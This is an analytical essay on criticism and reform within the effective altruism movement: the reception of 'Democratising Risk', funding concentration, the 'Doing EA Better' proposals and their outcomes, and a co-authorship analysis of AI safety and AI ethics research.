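Cremer and Kemp mainly objected that the definition of existential risk contains contested values. Bostrom's definition included the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and he counted a failure to reach technological maturity as one such loss. By that standard, a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major technological progress belongs in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Toby Ord left humanity's "potential"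 undefined in *The Precipice*, proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell whether our potential is safe before deciding what it is. They accepted that some disasters, such as a large asteroid strike, would ruin almost every future that anyone wants, so their objection applies most strongly to outcomes other than extinction.

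"Democratising Risk" proposed studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of which futures are best, which is one of its more useful suggestions. It pointed out that journalists kept reporting Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although he meant something broader. One sympathetic reader doubted that clearer terms would change many decisions, because they thought people's estimates differ mostly because people expect events to unfold differently.

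Whether the contested values matter depends on the size of the risk. A commenter on the forum post imagined someone with no interest in transhumanism who wants a population of eight billion ordinary people to continue on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who values future people at 1% of present ones. If each person lives 80 years, there will be ten trillion future people, who count as much as 100 billion people alive today. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a billion lives, not including the lives of people alive today.

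Bostrom, though, had considered a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist in the future. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point was worth far more than a billion lives. On the commenter's modest assumptions, that reduction is worth a billionth of a life. Only someone with unusual values therefore has reason to act on such tiny probabilities, but most people have reason to worry about AI if it has even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

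Cremer and Kemp objected that researchers ranked AI above better-understood dangers such as climate change partly because nobody could rule out speculative stories about how it might kill everyone. They did not estimate the chance that it would. Ord himself had called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in his book. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the ranking does not show that AI is safe, since a speculative danger can still be real.

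"Democratising Risk" also asked why Ord recommended research on safe AI instead of moratoria or surveys of citizens. It suggested that people who see advanced AI as part of a good future are reluctant to consider doing without it, and noted that the same field was readier to stop dangerous biological research. One commenter replied that they had regularly seen proposals within the community to stop or regulate AI. By 2024 MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide halt, so the community did consider the option, although MIRI had not reached that position by consulting the public.

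The paper is least fair to Bostrom on surveillance. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" he supposed that humanity might invent something that destroys civilisation by default, and discussed worldwide surveillance and preventive policing as a way to survive it. Cremer and Kemp wrote that he "argues for the need" for such systems, though a footnote acknowledged that some read him as merely speculating. Commenters pointed out that he was unsure whether the hypothesis was true and had described the dangers of surveillance at length.

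Cremer replied that how readers took the idea mattered more than what Bostrom intended. He had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had promoted it in popular talks. Her worry that people repeat an idea without its qualifications is reasonable and close to Vaughan's. But this time a long scholarly paper left out the qualifications, and Vaughan expected that kind of channel to preserve them.

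### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp called the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as people with decision-making power whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Almost any influential profession fits that definition, but their more specific evidence is stronger. Most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its funding came from a few technology fortunes. Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of this work concerned existential risk. Some of the field's scholars were already influencing British policy through a dedicated think tank.

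"Democratising Risk" argues that people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it, and that a wider group is likely to judge more accurately. It cites work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group can do better than a uniform one whose members are individually more accurate.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10%. Four experts with similar training put it at 18%, 20%, 20% and 22%, so their average is ten points too high. Four people with different backgrounds say 0%, 0%, 20% and 28%. Their guesses are off by twelve points on average, but the errors mostly cancel out, so the group's average of 12% is only two points too high. If these four had all seen the same film about killer robots and guessed between 25% and 35%, their errors would not have cancelled. A commenter who had written a doctoral thesis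 on democracy made the similar point that many results favouring democratic decisions assume voters are not systematically biased.

Cremer and Kemp wanted surveys, researchers with more varied values and backgrounds, and assemblies of ordinary citizens who would deliberate and decide whether to approve scholars' policy recommendations. Several commenters disagreed. One asked whether citizens without expertise should then replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Cremer answered that the paper had never suggested replacing experts. The same commenter noted that majorities had held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races, and expected that the world's median citizen would spend less on addressing risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Another complained that the paper had not discussed how a democratic process could include future generations.

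These are serious difficulties, but the prediction about spending can be tested. One participant suggested that longtermists with good arguments should be able to convince a random group of people. An assembly of such people would also show how persuasive the case for AI risk is to an audience that wasn't selected for its sympathies.

The sharpest criticism of "Democratising Risk" came from the commenter Rubi, who thought it covered too much and ignored obvious counterarguments. Bostrom and others favoured "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp wrote that it was unclear why this would work better than outright bans. Rubi could not believe that none of the paper's many reviewers had offered a reason.

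Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list open questions, somewhat like a research agenda, and that nobody expected the field's best-known papers to answer every objection. She was right that the standard should be the same for both sides. But a paper that calls a popular idea unclear should still give the supporters' best argument for that idea, and "Democratising Risk" did not do so here.

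### Before publication

The published version of "Democratising Risk" was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had sought out as likely sceptics. Many effective altruists among the readers engaged with the arguments, disagreed respectfully and improved the draft. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. The two wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over disputes about whether to publish and how funders and the scholars they criticised would react.

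Their most serious allegation was that some reviewers had tried to prevent publication. According to them, these reviewers were often senior scholars, who said in private that anyone who criticised EA's central figures might lose access to funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The same people had told them that the community was intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism. Cremer later wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an article for the news site Vox, that some had feared for the survival of the institutions where she and Kemp worked.

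Cremer and Kemp know firsthand what people said to them and which relationships they lost. They reported no threats from funders, and they wrote that they did not know whether the scholars' fears were justified. The forum post is therefore direct evidence that people in the field were afraid, but not that funders punished critics.

Other parts of the account are interpretation. The authors believed that a reviewer's identification with EA best predicted a hostile reaction, but they published no figures. Committed members were also more likely to hold the views the paper attacked, so loyalty and honest disagreement would be hard to tell apart. The authors also thought reviewers demanded far more proof from them than from people with orthodox ideas. This is plausible, but confirming it would require showing the same reviewers an equally ambitious paper in favour of the techno-utopian approach.

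They named none of the scholars, to protect their privacy. This was considerate, but it also means that readers can't hear the other side.

"Democratising Risk" began as a draft by Kemp and Émile Torres, who became a fierce public critic of longtermism. When Torres later disclosed this, a commenter called the failure to mention it extremely deceptive and asked whether it explained the paper's reception. Cremer, who uses the forum name CarlaZoeC, answered that she had joined in December 2020, that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres, and that the published paper was entirely different. She acknowledged that Torres's reputation among effective altruists was one reason for the split. But she said that the people whose reactions she had described knew nothing of the early draft. If that is correct, Torres's involvement can't explain their behaviour, though readers have only her account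 to rely on.

### After publication

Prominent people responded quickly. MacAskill wrote that he was sorry the authors had lost time and energy and had worried about funding. He offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism or longtermism, or to pass proposals to other funders. The head of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation, said it also wanted to fund such work. One grantmaker said they would not hold the paper against the authors or their institutions when making funding decisions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

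A former CEA employee who was about to join Open Philanthropy looked for evidence behind the fear. The Future of Humanity Institute had regularly received grants from Open Philanthropy, and the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end them. Kemp's centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no such funding to lose. Cremer agreed that she had not seen enough evidence to justify the senior scholars' reaction, and said her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was more concerned that researchers who influenced junior colleagues' funding and jobs had acted on the fear anyway.

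People can behave this way even if no funder ever retaliates. Suppose an institute gets $2 million a year from one donor, and its director thinks there is a 2% chance that a colleague's paper will end the grant. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, which may be more than the director thinks the paper is worth. If so, the director will advise against publishing, the donor will never learn of it, and nobody will find out whether the fear was warranted.

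Promises from funders can lower that 2%, but not to zero, because funders decide which criticism is acceptable. One said they welcomed criticism of orthodoxy only "so long as it's well argued", which leaves funders to judge what is well argued. Rubi thought funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong and harmful arguments, but added that nobody deserved to lose funding over this paper. Other commenters disagreed and wanted people to answer bad arguments instead of suppressing them. One pointed out that it is hard to separate judging the quality of research from disagreeing with its conclusions.

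The known outcomes for critics are mixed. Cremer wrote some time after publication that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, wiping out the fortune of the major EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, the forum post *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* proposed involving her in the movement's reform and said she deserved significant compensation. Neither suggests that she was blacklisted. However, in Vox she quoted a private message from someone who said that, after they criticised the system, somebody "decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". This is a direct claim of retaliation, but it is anonymous and readers can't check it.

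She also reported a dozen private messages of support, including one from a person who called themselves too cowardly to speak publicly. These messages are good evidence that some members censored themselves, but not of how many did, because people who felt free to criticise had no reason to write to her privately.

Publishing criticism took a lot of work even without retaliation. A commenter with experience of professional risk management said that effective altruists often downvoted criticism of how they thought about risk, or called it a straw man, unless the critic put in huge amounts of time. The commenter noted that Cremer and Kemp had found the work draining even though both had full-time research jobs. Someone without a salaried post could hardly produce 28 versions of a paper.

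### From the forum to Vox

By Cremer's account, the welcome led to little change. In February 2022 she gave MacAskill a list of proposals for making leaders and donors more accountable, and spent an hour in his office arguing for them. He told her that the leaders' opinions were quite diverse. He said he would forward her follow-up email to his team, but she never heard back. In Vox she wrote that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt any of her suggestions, although they had left 253 comments on the paper and run a contest for critical essays.

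This complaint differs from the one about publication because nobody was stopping her from speaking. Leaders are entitled to turn down a proposal, but if they give no reasons, the critic can't respond or improve it, and a friendly reception makes the lack of a decision harder to notice.

The article describes a draft CEA system for scoring people who attended EA conferences, which someone leaked to Cremer in 2019. It was called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", and rated people on qualities such as integrity, IQ and being "value-aligned". IQ earned points only above 120. People who worked on global poverty or climate change received low scores, and those who worked on AI or directly for EA organisations received the highest. The system's creator told Cremer that CEA had discarded it.

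The draft shows that some leaders considered ranking members partly by agreement and cause. This supports Cremer's earlier claims about value-alignment and intelligence. The ranking would have taken place at conferences, one of the channels favoured under the fidelity model. But the draft's creator had called one table "crappy" and "uncalibrated", and the document can't show that anyone lost an invitation or a job because of a score.

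Reactions to the article were again partly friendly. When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared it on the forum, a commenter thought it raised some very legitimate concerns but also took a few "potshots", and hoped Cremer would not give up on the community.

Cremer, one of the movement's best-known critics, largely agreed with Vaughan about the mass media. *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article, recalls how the German magazine *Stern* introduced its readers to effective altruism through her in 2017, when she was 22, under the headline "Why your banker can save more lives than your doctor". The headline simplifies earning to give in much the same way that Vaughan complained about. After FTX collapsed, Cremer found that journalists wanted her to blame MacAskill for it. She argued against this in several interviews and complained that people who speak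 to the press have little control over how journalists use their words.

### Controlled channels or a few funders

The scholars who opposed publication feared offending donors, and nothing in the authors' account suggests that they were worried about fidelity. By Vaughan's tests, a long academic paper that had gone through many rounds of comment was a good way to spread ideas. On its face, the case is therefore better evidence about the influence of funding than about the choice of channels for spreading ideas. Anyone who depends on one or two donors might behave the same way in a field with no fidelity norm.

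*What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous critic who warned in September 2022, before FTX collapsed, that relying heavily on very rich donors could conflict with the movement's commitment to rationality and critical thinking.

More funders would help critics only if they decided independently. Suppose a critic applies to five funders, and each has a 10% chance of rejecting her because of what she has written. The chance that all five reject her for that reason is one in 100,000 if they decide independently, but one in ten if four of them copy the first.

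Something like this copying came up in the same forum discussion. Michael Plant, founder of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, had argued since 2015 that the charity evaluator GiveWell should pay more attention to mental health and self-reported happiness. He felt that GiveWell's staff had more or less dismissed him until 2021. Other effective altruists kept asking him what GiveWell thought, and by his account Open Philanthropy deferred to it too. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that he had looked into happiness research himself in 2015 and found major problems with it. Open Philanthropy had published some of his conversation notes but no full explanation, so Plant could not easily tell whether it disagreed with him or had neglected the topic. Deference can therefore give a few funders more power than their money alone would.

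The authors wanted to split large funding bodies, but a commenter pointed out that most of these are private foundations and asked who could do it. The notes to the podcast episode *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp* (2023) list a forum post with the same objection in its title, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". Another commenter worried that funders with very different values would pay for projects that others thought harmful.

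Funding and control over ideas are hard to separate because the same donors paid for both the research and much of its distribution. Cremer says that Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried supported academic institutes, think tanks and journalism, including Vox's Future Perfect section. But Vox published Cremer's attack on the movement and disclosed a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation in the same article, so funding from these donors did not always prevent outlets from publishing criticism.

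Both explanations predict that a researcher who depends on Open Philanthropy will be cautious, so we can't use that researcher's silence to choose between them. Tenured professors who need no money from the movement but want its members' friendship and attention would be a better test. If they criticised freely while grantees kept quiet, funding would be the more likely cause, but if they kept quiet too, the cause would have to be something other than grants. Cremer and Kemp's experience suggests that both pressures were real, since they were warned about funding and also lost friends and mentors, which would have happened however many donors there were.

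## "Doing EA Better" and the reforms that followed

Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried had committed his wealth to effective altruism. His foundation's Future Fund, which paid for longtermist work, closed within a year of opening. The movement had given him a prominent platform, and MacAskill had tried to broker a deal between him and Elon Musk over buying Twitter. Members began to ask how far they should trust their leaders' judgement, and who could overrule it.

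Two months later about ten members, calling themselves ConcernedEAs, posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk and took their examples from it. They had written most of the text before FTX collapsed. They did not all agree with every point, and they stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and grants.

### FTX and forecasts of extinction

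ConcernedEAs quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund saw the existential risk to the fund itself. He therefore doubted that the same people could predict risks to humanity, which are more complex and further away.

John Halstead, who had researched climate change for the movement, replied in the comments that Cowen was using "existential risk" to mean both the extinction of humanity and the failure of an organisation. He said effective altruists had spent an enormous amount of time on the first and very little on the second.

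Another commenter imagined a forecaster who predicts an outbreak of "pigeon flu" next month, using arguments too technical for you to follow. If you learned that she had been badly wrong about Covid, Ebola and monkeypox, you would have good reason to ignore her. Elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would count against her less, and being terrible at video games would hardly count at all. The commenter thought the failure over FTX was like the statistics mistakes, because it was embarrassing evidence about general competence but not a failed forecast of the relevant kind.

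That seems about right, although others pointed out that, by the movement's own assumptions, losing the Future Fund made a catastrophe more likely, so people who claimed to manage such risks should have been watching for it. The warning signs may also have been hard to spot. One commenter knew of nobody who had proposed investigating Bankman-Fried's businesses when the Future Fund held an open competition for project ideas. FTX is a reason to trust the leaders' management less, but it bears less on the case for AI risk, which readers can examine without trusting anyone's business judgement.

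### Composition, structure and orthodoxy

According to ConcernedEAs, effective altruists try to reason well by recruiting clever people and training them to notice their biases. ConcernedEAs cited research on collective intelligence to argue that a group's judgement depends more on who belongs to it, how it distributes power and whether people feel able to speak up. They wanted diversity along "essentially all dimensions".

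Halstead called this claim clearly false. He cited one paper suggesting that a group's performance depends mainly on its members' individual intelligence, and another listing the costs of diverse teams. He added that people who make the argument seldom ask for more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists. ConcernedEAs conceded that "essentially all dimensions" was an overstatement, but maintained that the research as a whole gave some support to diversity of age and gender. This leaves the more modest claim that some kinds of variety help with some tasks. To apply it to AI risk, critics would need to show which missing perspectives would have changed a conclusion.

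ConcernedEAs equated value-alignment with orthodoxy, which they defined as the views that the movement's central institutions generally share. They listed longtermism, utilitarianism, the habit of putting a probability on every belief, and the techno-utopian approach to existential risk. A person can want to do as much good as possible and still reject all of these. ConcernedEAs said they had repeatedly seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the scientists were not value-aligned enough.

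ConcernedEAs also knew of a young member, trained in disaster risk reduction, whom effective altruists had repeatedly told to switch to AI alignment. Specialists in disaster risk reduction distinguish hazards, such as earthquakes, from vulnerabilities, such as badly built houses. ConcernedEAs thought that EA researchers concentrated on hazards such as AI and engineered pandemics, estimated a probability for each and worked on them separately, although disaster specialists had moved away from this approach decades earlier. Reducing vulnerability protects people against dangers nobody has predicted. But if advanced AI, unlike an earthquake, might actively work around people's defences, there is a stronger case for concentrating on the hazard itself.

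Halstead defended selection for shared values because he had worked in organisations that mixed effective altruists with other people, and found that the mix made the work much harder. Two people who disagree about whether stopping AI progress would be good will struggle to run a project together. This is a reason for an organisation to hire people who agree on its aims, but it doesn't justify every organisation in the field hiring people with the same views.

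ConcernedEAs also found it suspicious that the movement's priorities suited its donors. They wrote that AI was the threat most interesting to people who had made fortunes in computing. Halstead answered that longtermists wanted to slow down AI and some research on viruses, which would hurt technology investors. Both could be right, because a donor may be drawn to a subject and still fund work that costs his industry money. The suspicion justifies checking the arguments for prioritising AI more carefully, but it is not an argument against them.

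### Deep and shallow criticism

ConcernedEAs accepted that the movement welcomes some criticism. They called criticism shallow if it proposes technical adjustments, such as rating a charity programme 12% higher, to something everybody accepts. Deep criticism suggests that something is fundamentally wrong, and often that people have spent years on the wrong thing. One commenter's example of a shallow proposal was moving 1% of spending from bed nets to vitamin supplements, and their example of a deep one was giving up AI alignment to work on wealth inequality.

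The full definition of deep criticism is less tidy because it includes tone and politics. Deep criticism often sounds as if an outsider wrote it, while shallow criticism uses the movement's jargon and doesn't challenge capitalism. But someone could argue in friendly EA jargon that the whole case for AI risk fails. If members welcomed that argument and ignored an angry essay against capitalism, differences in tone, politics or quality would explain their reaction, rather than depth.

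Halstead offered his own work as a counterexample. He had co-written a critique claiming that most effective altruist spending had been highly suboptimal, and people had rewarded him for it. ConcernedEAs replied that he was well known, worked at a core organisation and was friendly to orthodoxy, and conceded that their definition had neglected the critic's seniority. Halstead then named Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom people had rewarded as a teenager for criticising EA views on economic growth. He also mentioned a recent forum post on interest rates and AI by writers he had never heard of. It had won a lot of support despite criticising much of the movement's research on when advanced AI would arrive.

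The last example is the most relevant here because the dates were central to many members' priorities, though the disagreement is still about when AI will become dangerous, not whether it will. But each counterexample weakens the charge, and adding seniority to the definition afterwards made the charge harder to test.

Halstead also asked which major critics besides Cremer and Kemp had needed pseudonyms or suffered serious consequences. ConcernedEAs answered that there were naturally few examples because fear had prevented people from publishing, and offered their own post as one. Halstead called this self-fulfilling, because they had chosen to be anonymous and then cited their anonymity as evidence. He was right that their anonymity shows only that they were afraid, not how many others kept quiet.

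In February 2023 ConcernedEAs republished this part of their critique as *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. A reader asked for at least one concrete example of a high-quality deep critique that effective altruists had not considered adequately. Another reader replied with an essay the extract had already mentioned, "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", by the pseudonymous Sven Rone. The essay had warned about taking money from crypto billionaires such as Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed, but it won nothing in the movement's 2022 criticism contest. According to ConcernedEAs, members also heavily downvoted a related comment giving reasons to be wary of him, and its author eventually deleted it.

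Rone's essay is a fair answer to the request, and its warning turned out to be important. The person who asked thought Rone would have had more impact by focusing less on conflicts of interest in general and more on saying that crypto was bad. Someone else thought the essay had said that crypto was bad. The essay is about donors, not AI, so it is an example of a neglected deep critique but not of a neglected objection to the movement's beliefs about extinction.

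### The 2022 contest

The organisers of the contest that passed over Rone awarded $120,000 in prizes to 31 of the 341 entries. One top prize went to Alex Bates for criticism of the model GiveWell uses to estimate how much good a charity does per dollar. The other went to Jennifer Lin for her review of "biological anchors", a method that compares the computing power of AI systems with that of brains to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the original forecast from one of its own researchers.

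The work on GiveWell was probably shallow by ConcernedEAs' standard, since it aimed to improve a model the movement already used. Lin's review is harder to classify because it was technical but criticized one of the best-known arguments about when AI would become dangerous. It won a top prize, which is evidence against the idea that the movement protected its central claims about AI from criticism.

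Rone's failure to win is weaker evidence of bias against deep criticism than it looks in hindsight. If each of the 341 entries had a 1% chance of being dramatically vindicated within a few months, there was a 97% chance that at least one would be. The judges did not know in advance which warning would come true, so they could easily have missed it without being biased. Showing bias would require comparing the losing essays with winners of similar quality.

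ConcernedEAs thought contests were useful mainly for specific, shallow criticism. They wanted organisations to pay teams of critics, including people who had left the movement, and to set up a clear way for the critics' findings to affect decisions. This last proposal matters even if one rejects the distinction between deep and shallow criticism, because an organisation can give a critic a prize without changing anything.

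### Cremer's list and the community vote

ConcernedEAs proposed dozens of reforms, many adapted from Cremer's list of structural reforms. They wanted members to be able to elect and recall leaders. They also called for splitting up the large funding bodies within three years, protecting whistleblowers within six months, and creating a foundation to investigate the movement itself.

Cremer's plan for grants was more cautious than critics of "democratic EA" sometimes implied. She wanted funding decisions to be collective within five years, but proposed starting with small sums in a safe cause area and trying several ways of making decisions. Meanwhile, randomly chosen members would evaluate the decisions of an existing funding committee. Experts would always have a role, and people would debate the arguments publicly before voting.

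In a proposal that bears directly on the fidelity norm, ConcernedEAs wanted community organisers and researchers to receive media training, "rather than being told to never speak to the press" and to forward journalists to CEA. They also thought members and the wider world should help create EA ideas, instead of institutions simply transmitting them from the top down. This challenges Vaughan's aim of delivering an existing idea intact, since outsiders might improve it. But spreading media work more widely might only produce more versions of the old ideas rather than better ones.

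The day after the critique appeared, Young (2023), in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, invited members to propose reforms in separate comments and vote on them. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest scored highest in the early voting, with 62 points. The member who proposed them cited Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy had disclosed all this. The member thought a strict rule would save people from having to decide how suspicious each case looked, and did not claim the grant was unprincipled.

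A proposal to read more research on disasters, the future and technology scored 51, as did one to let readers choose how the forum weighted votes. Regular users' votes count for more than newcomers' votes, in some cases 10 or 16 times as much. A comment could therefore receive 13 ordinary upvotes and two downvotes worth nine points each, and end at minus five. ConcernedEAs wanted every vote to count equally, because a low score hides a comment from most readers.

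A fund using quadratic funding, in which small donors decide how to divide a larger pot, scored 43. Each project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project should receive $10,000, whereas a project with a single $100 donation should receive only $100. When the pot is too small, the organisers scale the payments down. The method rewards broad support, so it needs some protection against one person posing as many donors.

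The vote was a poor guide to what members wanted. The forum weighted votes, so the people whose influence some reformers hoped to reduce had more say in the result. Wording also made a large difference. A proposal that institutions should "select for diversity" in hiring scored minus 21 on agreement, while one that organisations should aim to be less politically and demographically homogeneous scored plus 27. A commenter explained that people can support a goal without accepting every method of reaching it, and that the first proposal sounded like hiring a worse candidate for the sake of diversity. Young also posted a line below which proposals "shouldn't happen", but readers were unsure whether points measured a proposal's merits or only whether it deserved attention.

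### What became of the proposals

In 2023 Ozzie Gooen, Sam Donald and CEA's Julia Wise began a project to sort through possible reforms. They could advise organisations but had no authority over them, because each organisation answered to its own board. They concentrated on practical matters such as boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing rather than on turning the movement into a democracy.

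| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Members elect and recall leaders | Not adopted |
| Members help decide major grants | Not adopted by the large funders |
| Large funders split into smaller ones | Not adopted |
| A foundation to investigate the movement | Not set up |
| Stricter conflict-of-interest rules | No common rule; left to each organisation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No common scheme; the reform project worked on advice |
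| Equal votes on the forum | Not adopted |

Most of these proposals lapsed without a formal rejection because no central body could accept or refuse them. ConcernedEAs had complained that leaders rejected even small experiments in collective decision-making with little explanation. In April 2025, a forum member was still running a poll on whether some leadership positions should be elected.

In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects, including CEA and 80,000 Hours, would become independent organisations, and 80,000 Hours separated in 2025. This partly addressed ConcernedEAs' worry that very few people sat on the boards of very many institutions, although the legal and financial consequences of FTX probably influenced the decision more than their post did. In 2023 and 2024, forum users voted on how to divide a donation fund among charities. This resembled the first step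 of Cremer's plan, but the amounts were tiny compared with those Open Philanthropy controlled. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, remained the dominant funder.

### Objections to democratic control

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had previously made grants for an EA fund, said the reforms had not happened because nobody able to carry them out had decided to do so. He thought this was because the proposals weren't very good. He also thought that core organisations exist to do good, not to carry out the community's wishes, and that members may try to persuade a donor but have no right to demand that the money go elsewhere. He conceded that some organisations had implied they represented the community, and considered this bad behaviour.

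His point about ownership is a reply to anyone who claims a right to the money, but not to the argument that donors would make better decisions if they shared control. That argument might persuade a donor who cares only about results. Shlegeris accepted that handing power to people who disagree with you reduces the risk of an echo chamber, but so would giving half of Open Philanthropy's money to a randomly chosen Frenchman. Reformers therefore have to show that the new people would make better decisions, not just different ones.

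Halstead asked who would vote. He argued that if members controlled roughly $10 billion, people with other priorities would want to join, and he expected spending on AI, pandemics and farm animals to fall close to zero. ConcernedEAs replied that membership could depend on donations, work or participation over time, and that few people would pretend to be effective altruists for a small chance of being drawn by lot for an assembly.

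The reply works better against individuals than against organised groups. Suppose the movement has 10,000 members and draws an assembly of 100 at random. An outside group that persuades 500 supporters to join can expect about five seats, and one that persuades 10,000 can expect 50. The group gains influence in proportion to its numbers, even though no single supporter is likely to be chosen. A demanding membership test would keep most of them out, but it would also exclude many of the poorer and less committed people whose perspectives the reformers wanted. Another commenter, a lawyer who favoured moderate reform, said that whoever controlled the register of voters would ultimately control the money.

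The same lawyer thought that making EA more internally varied could make a whole field less varied. In global health, EA funders are small beside governments and the Gates Foundation, and much of their value comes from noticing what the others miss. If they became more like the other funders, the field would lose a distinctive approach. This is a good argument about global health, but it was weaker for existential risk, where ConcernedEAs described Open Philanthropy's role as almost hegemonic. A mistake by the main funder is harder to correct when few others fund the work.

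Halstead suggested setting up one democratic fund and seeing whether anyone gave to it, though he wouldn't give to it himself. His test would measure donors' confidence in the fund rather than the quality of its grants. Cremer's parallel experiments come closer to measuring quality, because people could compare grants chosen in different ways. For AI safety, though, it might take many years to learn which grants had helped.

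Several readers also saw a political agenda in the proposals. One commenter asked whether they amounted to "Doing EA Lefter?" and whether the movement should be as open to conservative critics as to anti-capitalist ones. ConcernedEAs' own argument about diversity implies that it should be, and their list did include variety of political belief. The commenter also objected that ConcernedEAs seemed to assume effective altruists dismissed some critiques because they were closed-minded, when the critiques might just be bad. People can be open to criticism without accepting it, as long as they consider the argument seriously and say what is wrong with it.

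### Whether the debate refutes the charge

Halstead thought the movement was unusually open to criticism, and there is some evidence for this. Members paid for criticism, read a very long attack on their institutions and argued with it in detail. One commenter who had experience of charities and academia had found people in those fields "far pricklier far faster" than effective altruists. This is one person's impression, but it is right to compare effective altruists with other communities, since every community resists criticism to some degree.

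The discussion also contains evidence for the other side. A member who had written critical posts told Shlegeris that his reply would discourage people from criticising the movement. Shlegeris answered that he would prefer the forum without that member's critical writing, which he found unhelpful and distracting. Another commenter said that a newcomer who read this would delete their drafts. Shlegeris explained that he was judging the writing and seldom held it against the writer. But he ran an organisation that hired people, so a cautious reader might not rely on that distinction. Other members openly rebuked him, which would be less likely if nobody in the community dared to contradict senior people.

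This public argument is good evidence that effective altruists do not suppress deep criticism altogether. Criticism may still rarely change who makes decisions, and the fate of the reforms supports that view. The argument is also weak evidence of how members would treat someone who denied that AI was dangerous, because ConcernedEAs did not deny it. Several of them worked on AI risk, and they questioned only why it received such a huge emphasis.

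## The separation of AI safety research from academia

The dispute over reform relied heavily on what members said about one another, but scientific papers list their authors, so researchers can count who works with whom. They have used these records to compare AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions.

### Who writes with whom

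Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with the 102,329 papers that twelve academic conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, kept the papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to discard those that didn't belong to either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

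They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. About 45% of the papers had only safety keywords ("pure safety"), 46% had only ethics keywords ("pure ethics"), and under 10% had both ("mixed"). They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

Homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, is measured here as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. Based on these percentages, about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors, and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half the links would have been between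 the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations are between authors who lean the same way, towards safety or ethics. They overstate this result when they conclude that these collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one subject. Two people who wrote a paper together can't be a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, because the paper counts towards both their scores. Every link across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed record whom Roytburg and Miller placed on one side, and 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records.

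Sharing a paper also makes co-authors more likely to get the same label. If two people write one safety paper together, and each writes two more papers with others, choosing the subject of each of those by coin toss, each will have mostly safety papers unless both of their tosses come up ethics, which happens a quarter of the time. The two will get the same label 62.5% of the time, although neither prefers either field. Roytburg and Miller compared their figure with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes this effect, so the comparison doesn't correct for it. It is hard to say how much of the gap between 50% and 83% the effect explains, but it would matter most for authors with only two or three papers.

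Few people connect AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lay on 88%. But with shuffled labels the figures were still 53% and 86%, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people with many co-authors. Distance is a more useful measure. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks, which is a real but modest gap.

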